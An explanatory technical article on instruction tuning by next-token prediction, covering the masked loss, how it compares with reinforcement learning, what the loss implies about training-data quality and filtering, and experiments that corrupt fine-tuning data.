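# Why instruction tuning by next-token prediction depends on data quality, and what filtering the data costs

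## How instruction tuning works and why it uses next-token prediction

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. In a shorter second stage, called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the base model on instructions paired with responses, so that it answers requests the way a chatbot's users expect.

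The second stage keeps the same training task, predicting the next piece of text, and changes only the text. Developers have therefore mostly tried to improve instruction following by writing, generating or filtering the responses in that text.

A base model needs this second stage because it continues the text it is given, and the continuation of an instruction is not always an answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give examples in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT. They used GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests. Given some code and a question about a list in it, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped there. Both are reasonable continuations, since story prompts often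 come in lists and questions about code often come from exams. Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. So the base model can often do the task, but it doesn't do it reliably when the text before it is a bare request.

### The training text and the loss

A training example might pair the instruction "What is the capital of Tanzania?" with the response "The capital is Dodoma." Before training, software uses a chat template to join the two into one string: a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and a marker that ends the message. *Instruction Fine-tuning*, a chapter of *The RLHF Book*, explains that the same template is used with the finished model. The software inserts the user's question and adds the marker that opens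 the assistant's turn. The model then continues the text, as it did before tuning, but an answer is now the likely continuation.

The software then cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. At each position the model assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. The loss is a number that training tries to make small. For SFT it is

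L = −Σ_t m_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here t is a position in the string, y_t is the token at that position, y_<t is the text before it, and x is the instruction. p(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The mask m_t is 1 on response tokens and 0 on instruction tokens, so the model uses the instruction as context, but its predictions of the instruction's tokens do not count toward the loss.

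With made-up probabilities, and treating each word as one token, the example works out as follows.

| Response token | Probability the model gives it | Contribution to the loss (−log p) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| capital | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Dodoma | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| end-of-message marker | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| **Total** | | **5.44** |

More than half of the loss comes from one token, "Dodoma". A training step adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the total loss, which means raising the probabilities in the middle column. If training raised the probability of "Dodoma" from 0.05 to 0.50 and left the others unchanged, the loss would fall to 3.14.

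The average loss per token here is 0.91. Researchers often report the exponential of that average, called perplexity, which here is about 2.5. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. A value of 2.5 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

At every position, the model predicts the next token from the reference response so far, even if it would have written something else. When it predicts the full stop, the word before it is "Dodoma", even though the model gave that word only a 5% chance. Because the whole reference response is known in advance, the hardware can compute all six predictions in one pass. The model learns to stop from the last row of the table. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-Instruct* that plain GPT-3 usually responded to instructions with irrelevant and repetitive text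 and did not stop at a sensible point.

Masking the instruction has been common practice for years. Wang and colleagues give the prompt zero weight in the loss, and *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes masks that keep only the assistant's tokens. In conversations with several turns, some developers compute the loss only on the final reply, while others mask the user's turns and compute it on every reply. A few researchers have also tried training on the instruction tokens.

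### Why developers use this loss

Ouyang and colleagues called next-token prediction on web pages misaligned, because predicting a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their first training step kept next-token prediction but replaced the web pages with text in which someone follows an instruction.

The main alternative to SFT is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own responses, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer can be a program, such as a test that runs the model's code, or a reward model, which is a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer. RL can work toward a goal that nobody has written out as text, and Ouyang and colleagues used it for their later steps. But SFT is easier to start with from a base model in nearly every practical respect.

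SFT uses next-token prediction partly because the code already exists. SFT and pretraining share a loss, so a team that has just pretrained a model needs only a new dataset and a mask. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their pretraining codebase also handled SFT, but its support for RL was still unfinished. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes another open model family, reports running SFT on the same infrastructure as pretraining.

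SFT also gets more training signal than RL from each example. A 200-token response gives 200 targets, each with a known right answer. InstructGPT's reward model returned a single number for a whole response, with no indication of which words raised or lowered it. And if every response the model samples at the start of RL training fails, all the scores are equally bad and there is nothing to reinforce. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) devotes a chapter to this cold-start problem. SFT avoids it because the dataset supplies good responses, however bad the model's own attempts are.

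SFT also requires less data and machinery than RL. For InstructGPT, SFT needed about 13,000 prompts with written responses. The RL step needed a reward model, trained on contractors' rankings of several outputs for each of a further 33,000 prompts. It also needed another 31,000 prompts and fresh samples from the model throughout training. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters partly because training one at 175 billion could be unstable.

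The difference between SFT and RL also appears in how much compute they use. A common unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per second for a day. SFT of the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RL took 60, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Ettinger and colleagues also used more compute for RL than for SFT on their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. One SFT run used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. The first RL run lasted about five days, with at least a day lost to stability problems, and the team later extended it by 21 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 113,000 GPU-hours. They chose to extend it because longer RL kept improving the model, so this figure is not the minimum compute RL needs.

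These figures somewhat understate the resources SFT needs because they leave out the work of producing the responses, which makes up much of the total. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that two other reasoning models generated about 2.3 million training examples for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model.

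A low loss also doesn't guarantee good responses. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model for 16 passes over the SFT data. After the first pass the model was overfitting, so its loss on held-out examples got worse, but further passes still improved the ratings that people gave its responses. The loss measures how well the model predicts one particular reference text, and a response can be good without resembling that text.

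### Early history

The name "instruction tuning" comes from Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), whose Google paper *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* introduced a model called FLAN. They took 62 existing research datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, and wrote ten instruction templates for each. They then trained a 137-billion-parameter base model on this data, always leaving out the type of task they meant to test. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. Training on the same data without the instructions gave much worse results, so practice on many tasks does not fully explain the gain. Tuning helped on only three of seven tasks that already took the form of finishing a sentence or paragraph. This fits the account above, that a base model has little to gain from tuning when the task is already to continue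 the text.

A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reported similar results for T0, an 11-billion-parameter model that matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

InstructGPT changed where the data came from. Its SFT examples were requests that customers had sent to OpenAI or that contractors had made up, with responses written by the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues compared this data with two research collections, FLAN and T0, by training GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from each, using the same kind of training. Raters preferred the FLAN version about 30% of the time and the T0 version about 27% when each was compared with the GPT-3 model tuned on OpenAI's much smaller set of about 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to research datasets favoring tasks with easily checked answers, such as classification,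 while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. The test prompts also came from OpenAI's customers, which gave OpenAI's data an advantage.

To avoid the expense of contractors, Wang and colleagues wrote 175 example tasks, had GPT-3 generate about 52,000 new instructions with responses, and trained GPT-3 on its own output. Its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, rose from 6.8 to 39.9 on a benchmark of unseen tasks, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. When one of the researchers checked 200 of the generated examples, only 58% had a correct and acceptable response. Any account of data quality has to allow for such a large improvement from a dataset with so many errors.

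*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed that instruction tuning could be done cheaply. The Stanford team generated 52,000 examples with a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, for under $500, and tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them in three hours for under $100. In a blind comparison rated by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was small, the raters had a stake in the result, and it compared single answers to fairly ordinary requests. Alpaca also picked up text-davinci-003's style, so its answers were shorter than ChatGPT's.

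### SFT in current training pipelines

SFT is now usually the first of several training stages that developers together call post-training. Ettinger and colleagues trained their reasoning models in the standard order, with SFT first, then preference training, then RL, and saw gains at each stage. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and pushes the model towards the better one. Some of these pairs come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades a response or picks the better of two. Researchers also use LLM judges to evaluate finished models and, as later sections describe, to score training data.

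In most reports from 2026, SFT still comes before RL. The *ZGCM-1* pipeline goes directly from SFT to RL, using SFT to establish how the model responds and RL to add capability in areas such as mathematics and code. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers built a set of specialist models, each fine-tuned and then trained with RL. They then replaced a final RL stage with on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from teachers while writing the text itself. Text that a model produces during its own training is called on-policy data. SFT data is usually not on-policy, because people or other models wrote it.

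The order is a convention, and some teams depart from it. *K2-Horizon* applied SFT after RL for three of its model sizes. Ettinger and colleagues also released experimental models that went directly from the base model to RL. The loss has barely changed. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean and English model that went through two separate SFT stages, one for step-by-step reasoning and one for direct answers. Both stages minimise the same negative log-likelihood as in the Tanzania example.

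That formula has no term for truth or helpfulness. If the response in the dataset had been "The capital is Dar es Salaam", the same calculation would have raised the probability of the wrong city. Alpaca does give this wrong answer, though Taori and colleagues do not trace whether the error came from the tuning data or from LLaMA. Yet GPT-3 improved greatly when tuned on data that was wrong about two times in five. These results do not explain why the content of the dataset matters so much, or which parts of it matter.

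## What the loss function implies about data quality

Suppose that training could push the SFT loss as low as it can go. To see what the model would then do, take one instruction x and imagine that the dataset holds many responses to it. Let q(y | x) be the share of those responses that read y, and p(y | x) the probability the model gives to the whole response y, which is the product of its token probabilities. The average loss is

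L = −Σ_y q(y | x) log p(y | x)

Adding and subtracting Σ q log q splits this into two terms:

L = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) = −Σ q log q is the entropy of the data. It measures how much the responses vary, and training can't change it. KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q/p) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's. It is never negative. To see why, note that log u is at most u − 1 for any positive u, so −KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(p/q) is at most Σ q (p/q − 1), which is at most zero because probabilities sum to 1. The divergence is zero only if p = q for every response, so the loss is smallest when the model gives each response exactly the probability it has in the dataset.

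Researchers call KL(q ‖ p) the forward KL because it averages over the data. *Distill Where You Fail* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the reverse KL of on-policy distillation, which averages over the model's own outputs. Under the forward KL, a response that occurs in the data but has almost no probability under the model adds a very large term to the loss, since −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. To reach a low loss, the model therefore has to give appreciable probability to every response in the dataset, including those its developers don't want it to imitate.

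The formula weights each response only by how often it occurs. If a third of the responses open with a compliment, the best-fitting model opens with a compliment a third of the time. If half of them give a wrong date, it gives the wrong date half the time. It also reproduces omissions, so if the data contains no admissions of ignorance, the model never produces one.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

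Suppose ten people answer the same question. Eight write A, which is correct, and two write B. The best-fitting model gives A a probability of 0.8, for an average loss of 0.50. A model that gives A a probability of 0.99 is more accurate, but its average loss is 0.93 because its loss on each B answer is 4.6. Training on this data would make the second model less accurate.

How much harm the two B answers do depends on how the software picks an answer from the fitted model. If it samples according to the model's probabilities, it gives B 20% of the time. If it always picks the most likely answer (greedy decoding), it never gives B.

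Now suppose six of the ten people are wrong. If all six make the same mistake, it has a probability of 0.6 and greedy decoding gives it every time, which is worse than sampling. But if they make six different mistakes, each has a probability of 0.1 against 0.4 for the correct answer, and greedy decoding is always right. Shared errors therefore do more harm than errors scattered at random, but the two datasets have the same error rate, so you can't tell them apart by counting bad examples.

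This may be part of the reason *Self-Instruct* worked despite its many faulty responses. If the faults were unrelated, the responses would have had little in common except that each tried to answer its instruction. *Self-Instruct* did not sort the errors this way, so this explanation is untested. The same reasoning is less reassuring about datasets like Alpaca, in which one model writes every response. A model that has learned a falsehood is likely to repeat it whenever the subject comes up, so its responses will share the same error.

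Unlike these examples, an SFT dataset usually has one response per instruction, not ten. Within the dataset, a bad response can be offset only by responses to other instructions that the network treats as similar. Thousands of examples affect whether an answer should be polite, how long it should be and when it should stop, so a few odd ones have little effect. But perhaps only one example involves the capital of Tanzania. If that example is wrong, only what the model learned in pretraining counteracts it.

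### What a single training step does

The network doesn't output probabilities directly. It computes a score z_i, called a logit, for each entry i in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). If y is the reference token, the loss at that position is

−log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the loss with respect to the reference token's logit, z_y, is p_y − 1, and its derivative with respect to any other logit z_i is p_i. Training moves the logits against the derivative, so it raises the reference token's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers each other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Beyond Log Likelihood* as one case of a formula that covers a family of losses.

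A reference token to which the model gives a probability of 0.01 thus pulls with a strength of 0.99, about ten times as hard as a token at 0.9, which pulls with a strength of 0.1. In the earlier Tanzania example, "Dodoma" has a probability of 0.05 and pulls with a strength of 0.95, while the full stop pulls with a strength of 0.1. The stronger pull is useful here because "Dodoma" is the token the model most needs to learn, but a typing error with the same probability would have pulled just as hard.

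*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) explains that SFT treats each observed token as the one correct continuation, training towards a target that gives that token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. The paper also points out that when the model gives the observed token a low probability, the token may be noise, or the model may lack the knowledge SFT is supposed to supply. The loss treats both cases the same way, so some researchers have designed losses that downweight low-probability tokens.

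Surprising tokens are more common in some subjects than in others. Li and colleagues measured the average probability that models gave to the tokens of several training sets before any SFT. On mathematics it was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B. It was about 0.5 on medical reasoning and about 0.01 on puzzles about letters drawn with keyboard characters. So on the puzzles nearly every token pulls at close to full strength. On mathematics the average pull is about 0.2, and a small number of surprising tokens can account for a large part of the update, so it matters a good deal whether those tokens are insights or mistakes.

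These strengths apply to the logits. The step also changes weights that the network uses to predict every other token and follow every other instruction, and the formula does not describe how this affects those outputs.

### No wrong answers and no important tokens

Reinforcement learning (RL) can make a bad response less likely, whereas an SFT dataset contains only responses to imitate. Han and colleagues express this difference in RL notation. RL multiplies each token's gradient by an "advantage", which is positive for choices that turned out better than expected and negative for worse ones. In SFT, the advantage is 1 for every token in the dataset.

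Training does push other tokens down, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. But it pushes each one down in proportion to the probability the model assigned it, regardless of how bad it is. When "Dodoma" is the reference, a training step lowers the false "Dar" and also "now", which could have begun a good answer.

For the same reason, the loss can't distinguish a serious mistake from a harmless difference in wording. In the Tanzania example, a model that gives "Dodoma" a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.00 on that token and will probably name the wrong city. Suppose a second model gives the right city a high probability but usually begins its answer with "It's", so it gives "The" a probability of 0.05. Its loss on "The" is also 3.00, though a reader would consider only the first model wrong.

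*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) expresses the same point as an equation. If y* is the reference response and the model samples its own responses y, the direction of the SFT update is

E_{y ~ p} [ (1[y = y*] / p(y | x)) ∇ log p(y | x) ]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and the indicator 1[y = y*] is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. This has the form of an RL update. The reward is zero for everything except a word-for-word copy of the reference, so a correct paraphrase gets the same reward as nonsense. Dividing by p makes the reward for the copy very large when the model assigns the reference a low probability. The paper attributes SFT's weak generalisation to this factor, since it leads the model to fit rare exact matches.

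The 1/p factor also helps SFT quickly learn good responses that the model rarely produces. In ordinary RL, a response with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in a million samples, so learning it takes a very long time. SFT learns it at full strength from the first step because the factor cancels its rarity, though the same factor makes SFT vulnerable to bad examples.

Reversing the sign of the loss on bad responses turns them into negative examples, but *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that this makes training unstable when the data comes from a fixed set. The reversed term is log p, which training can lower without limit by driving the probability of a single bad response towards zero. The logits then fall towards minus infinity and the model eventually breaks down. In the paper's experiments with Llama 3 8B on school mathematics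 problems, this naive method lost a lot of accuracy as the model moved away from the one that had produced the data. Leaving out the bad responses keeps the objective bounded and training stable. Le Roux and colleagues say this has an opportunity cost, because on hard problems there may be few good responses to learn from and a developer has to generate many failures to find them.

### Errors in long responses

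During SFT, the model always continues the reference response. When people use the model, it continues its own text, including any mistakes, and it may not have been trained to continue after them.

Researchers in robotics met this problem first in behaviour cloning, which means training a controller to copy recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell proved the standard result in 2010, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states it briefly. If a task has H steps and the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator visits, the learner's total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most about min(H, εH²). The H² appears because one mistake can affect every later step. The first mistake happens at any given step with probability at most about ε, and in the worst case the learner never recovers and loses the reward from every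 remaining step, which is H/2 steps on average. Summing over the H steps where the first mistake could happen gives roughly εH²/2.

With ε = 0.01 and H = 200, a learner that always recovered would make about two mistakes. The quadratic term is 400, which is more than the number of steps, so the bound allows a mistake at every step. A similar calculation is common for language models. If each token is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a 200-token response is entirely right with probability 0.99^200 ≈ 0.13.

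That figure assumes that errors are independent and that a single wrong token spoils the response. Neither assumption suits ordinary text very well. Most tokens have acceptable substitutes, and a model can correct an earlier error. If only ten of the 200 tokens could ruin the answer, the same error rate would give a 0.99^10, or about 0.90, probability of an acceptable response. But one error can also make others more likely, as when a model generates more false claims to support a false statement it has just made.

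One remedy is to collect data on the learner's own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, in which the learner acts, an expert labels the situations it reaches, and the learner retrains on the old and new data together. In language-model terms, this is on-policy training. DAgger beat earlier approaches at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

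*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic for the log loss, which language models use. Ross and Bagnell's analysis counts wrong actions at each step, but the log loss summed over a response measures how likely the model is to produce the whole response. Suppose the demonstrator always gives the same response to the same instruction. The summed loss L is then minus the log of the product of the token probabilities, so the model reproduces the full response with probability e^(−L). If L is 0.1, the model gets the entire response right about 90% of the time, whether it has 20 tokens or 2,000.

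Foster and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, L need not grow with task length. If it did, longer tasks would still increase the learner's shortfall. With n demonstrations, the shortfall is at most on the order of R log|Π| / n, where R is the largest total reward available and |Π| is the number of different policies the model could represent. H does not appear in this bound, but if every step carries its own reward, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to length, not its square. They also trained a simulated walking robot and an Atari player on tasks of various lengths, and the shortfall did not grow with length. A simpler test on text generation mostly agreed, although they call those results more nuanced.

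The theorem applies only if the model uses the same parameters at every step, as a language model does, and can represent the demonstrator exactly. The second condition is doubtful when a small network imitates people or a much larger network. The favourable result is also limited to deterministic demonstrators. Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when the demonstrator varies its behaviour and every step carries a reward, though growth becomes linear roughly when mistakes are recoverable.

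SFT data is usually of this second kind, since 40 contractors will not write the same reply to the same request. Consistency therefore seems to have some value apart from correctness, because a dataset that answers similar requests in similar ways is closer to the deterministic case, where long responses are less of a problem.

The guarantee covers only the distance between the learner and the demonstrator, however long the sequence is. Foster and colleagues do not assume that the demonstrator is good, and a learner that perfectly imitates a wrong demonstrator will also be wrong.

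### Filtering as a 1-or-0 reward

The loss does not distinguish good responses from bad ones, so that judgement has to come from somewhere else. Qin and Springenberg (2025) show formally in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that filtering the data supplies it.

Let q now be the distribution of responses in the unfiltered pool, and let R(y) be 1 if the filter keeps response y and 0 if it drops it. Treat R as a reward. An RL algorithm would try to maximise the average reward of the model's own responses, which is

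J = Σ_y p(y) R(y) = Σ_y q(y) · (p(y)/q(y)) · R(y)

For any positive u, u is at least 1 + log u. This is the inequality that showed the KL divergence is never negative. Applied to u = p/q, it gives

J ≥ constant + Σ_y q(y) R(y) log p(y)

The constant does not depend on the model. Because R is 1 for the kept responses and 0 for the others, the sum equals the share of the pool that the filter keeps, multiplied by the average of log p over the kept responses. That average is the negative of the SFT loss on the filtered dataset. Minimising this loss therefore maximises a lower bound on an RL objective in which the reward is the filter's decision. Qin and Springenberg note that the mathematics is old but that few people had applied it to large models. They extend it to filters that grade responses. If a developer samples examples in proportion to their grades, SFT maximises a lower bound on the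 average grade.

SFT on an unfiltered pool is then equivalent to giving every response a reward of 1. A filter's mistakes also become mistakes in the reward. If an LLM judge keeps long answers because they look thorough, SFT on those answers in effect trains the model to write longer ones.

Maximizing a lower bound on an objective doesn't necessarily maximize the objective itself, as a small example from Qin and Springenberg shows. An agent can pull a left lever, which gives a reward of 1 half of the time, or a right lever, which always gives 1. The unfiltered data come from an agent that picks levers at random and averages a reward of 0.75. Filtering keeps only the rewarded pulls, which include twice as many right pulls as left pulls. A model fitted to them therefore pulls right two thirds of the time and averages 5/6, or about 0.83. That is better than the random agent, but always pulling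 right would average 1.

The bound explains why training stops there. It equals 0.75 for the random agent, which is the true reward, and 0.79 for the fitted model, a little under the true 0.83. For an agent that always pulls right, it is minus infinity, because the kept data still contains left pulls and that agent gives them zero probability. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) restate the result in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* and explain that the bound is exact only when u = 1, where the model matches the distribution that produced the data, and becomes looser as training moves the model away from that distribution. Qin and Springenberg attribute the problem to discarding the failures, because the kept data does not record that the left lever failed half the time. Greedy decoding would solve this example, but only because the better lever also has more of the surviving examples, which makes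 right the likelier choice.

The connection to RL is closer when the model being trained, p, also generates the pool of responses. The gradient of J is then the probability of a kept response multiplied by the average gradient of log p over kept responses, and that average is the SFT update. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that the SFT and RL updates point in the same direction, and *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same equivalence with the scale factor written out. SFT on such a pool therefore has the same cold-start problem as RL.

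The equality holds only for the first update, because that update changes the model but not the collected responses. Le Roux and colleagues describe several published methods that generate responses, filter them, fine-tune on them and then generate new ones. For responses written by people or by another model, only the bound applies, and it may not be close.

### Demonstrators who know more than the model

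John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that training a model on a true, well-written response can still teach it a bad habit.

In a talk reported by The Decoder, Schulman pictured a language model as containing something like a graph of facts, held with varying confidence. Fine-tuning on a modest number of questions and answers mostly teaches the model how to read answers off this graph. If a labeller writes a correct answer that is already in the graph, the model learns to give answers that the graph supports. If the labeller knows the answer but it is not in the graph, the model learns to make definite statements that the graph does not support, even though the labeller's answer is correct. Schulman claimed that a model trained this way learns to guess. If the labeller writes "I don't know" in reply to a question that the model could have answered, the model learns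 to withhold answers that are in the graph.

The 1 − p gradient suggests how this could happen. If the model does not know a fact, it assigns the reference token a low probability, so the gradient is large. The resulting update can store this one fact, but it can also make specific names and dates more likely, and expressions of doubt less likely, whenever a question has this form. Both changes lower the loss on the example, but the second also carries over to other questions the model can't answer.

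The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* makes the same argument about confidence in general. A demonstrator who knows more than the model makes it systematically overconfident, and one who knows less makes it underconfident. Goldberg (2023) set out the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, an essay on why RL should be better than learning from demonstrations. A labeller who writes an SFT response can't see where the model's knowledge ends. RL could help the model learn this because the scorer sees the model's own answers and can mark a wrong guess below an admission of ignorance.

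If Schulman is right, an example's quality depends partly on the model being trained. "The capital is Dodoma" is a good example for a model that already stores this fact and slightly harmful for one that doesn't. A fact-checking filter would pass it in both cases. Answers from a strong teacher model would also be riskier for a weak student than the teacher's accuracy suggests.

Some evidence supports this. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's false answers to questions beyond its knowledge tend to resemble the responses attached to the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. This is close to what the argument implies, since those examples show the model what to do when it does not know. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned small models on answers written by other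 models, and found that answers from larger models led to more wrong answers on questions the small models had not seen. This fits too, but larger models also write differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what they know. Gekhman and colleagues tested the idea more directly by controlling how many unknown facts the training data contained.

SFT is probably not the only cause of guessing. The Fields Institute talk abstract *Why Language Models Hallucinate* partly blames evaluations, which reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A developer who selects models by such evaluations would favour guessing even if the training data contained none.

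### When an imitator beats its demonstrators

A model can do better than everyone who wrote its training data, even though the best-fitting model reproduces the data's errors in the same proportions and may guess where the writers knew the answer. This can happen when the writers make different errors rather than the same ones.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model that learns from several experts, with each training example labelled by one of them at random. By the forward-KL result, the best-fitting model in this setting is the average of the experts' distributions. Sampling directly from this model gives an expected reward equal to the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's reward.

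Lowering the temperature changes this. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before sampling. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and near 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely option. Zhang and colleagues show that low temperature works as a majority vote among the experts. They prove that low-temperature sampling beats a lone expert who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. It also beats a group of experts who are each reliable in one area and random elsewhere, as long as the test covers more than one area.

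Greedy decoding tolerates a surprising amount of noise in the training data. Suppose an expert answers a question with 100 possible answers by picking at random 90% of the time and giving the right answer otherwise. The right answer then has a probability of 0.109, and each wrong one has 0.009. With enough data, greedy decoding picks the right answer every time, even though 89% of the training labels are wrong.

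Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained 50-million-parameter models to predict moves in games from the website Lichess, and capped the rating of the players in each model's training data. The models received no information about ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500 against the chess program Stockfish. The advantage came mostly from a small share of positions, where one player might blunder but most would not.

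A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less diverse data, which fits the argument, since a vote can only cancel mistakes that the voters don't share. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied simulated experts with different areas of knowledge and again found that diverse data helps. They distinguish cancelling errors from two other ways a model can surpass its experts, by selecting among their skills or by generalising beyond them.

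Chess suits voting because a position has only a few dozen legal moves, and two players who agree write the same move. In open-ended text, people who agree can use different words. If six of ten responses are right but phrased in six ways, and the other four repeat one wrong sentence, the wrong sentence is the most likely complete response. Voting on text therefore works only to the extent that the network groups responses by meaning.

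### What the theory leaves open

None of these results shows how large the effects are in a pretrained model. The forward-KL result applies to a model that fits unlimited data perfectly. With one response per instruction, a model that fit the actual dataset perfectly would recite it, and developers stop training well before that point. The model's response to a new instruction therefore depends on how the network generalises, and the loss function implies little about that.

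Foster and colleagues' bound has a similar weakness with realistic numbers. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent up to 2^(112 billion) policies, so log|Π| may be as large as 78 billion. With InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations, the bound on the shortfall is about 6 million, even though the reward can't exceed 1. A better measure of the network's complexity would give a smaller number, but the bound still wouldn't be a practical way to predict the results of an SFT run. It is useful for how it depends on length.

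Li and colleagues observe that the classical case for the log loss also assumes training from scratch, and that a pretrained model's existing knowledge can undermine it. SFT starts from a model trained on a large part of the web, so an example that gives the wrong capital of Tanzania conflicts with what the model learned from many other pages. The model could lower its loss on that example by changing which city it gives as the capital, or by learning to answer such questions in one short sentence that names a city, which is what the developer wanted. The gradient pushes the model toward both changes, and only experiments can measure how much of each occurs.

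## Experiments that corrupt or strip down the training data

The most direct way to measure how much a fault in the data matters is to add it on purpose, train the same model on the clean and damaged data, and compare the results. Researchers have done this with wrong answers, typos, facts the model had never learned and deliberately bad advice. Others have removed parts of the data that seem essential, such as the instructions, and checked what the model still learns.

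### Wrong answers and misspelled inputs

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares damage to the response with damage to the input. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on three tasks: classifying reviews as positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. They set the noise level at 20%, 30% or 40%. To corrupt responses, they flipped the review's label or substituted an unrelated answer or translation from elsewhere. To corrupt inputs, they left the response alone and put typing errors into about 10% of the input's words, or grammatical errors into about 15%. These are the results at the 40% level, all on the same clean test sets:

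| Task (measure) | Model | Clean data | Wrong responses | Typos in input | Grammar errors in input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions (word overlap, F1) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
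| Translation (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong responses caused nearly all the harm. Errors in the input caused little, probably because the loss mask excludes the input. The study did not test garbled responses, which would count toward the loss.

Single cells in this table are weak evidence. Llama-2 scored 52.2 on questions when 30% of the training answers were wrong and 73.9 when 40% were wrong. It also did slightly better when trained with 30% of the review labels flipped than when trained on clean data. The team repeated only one of the performance conditions with extra random seeds.

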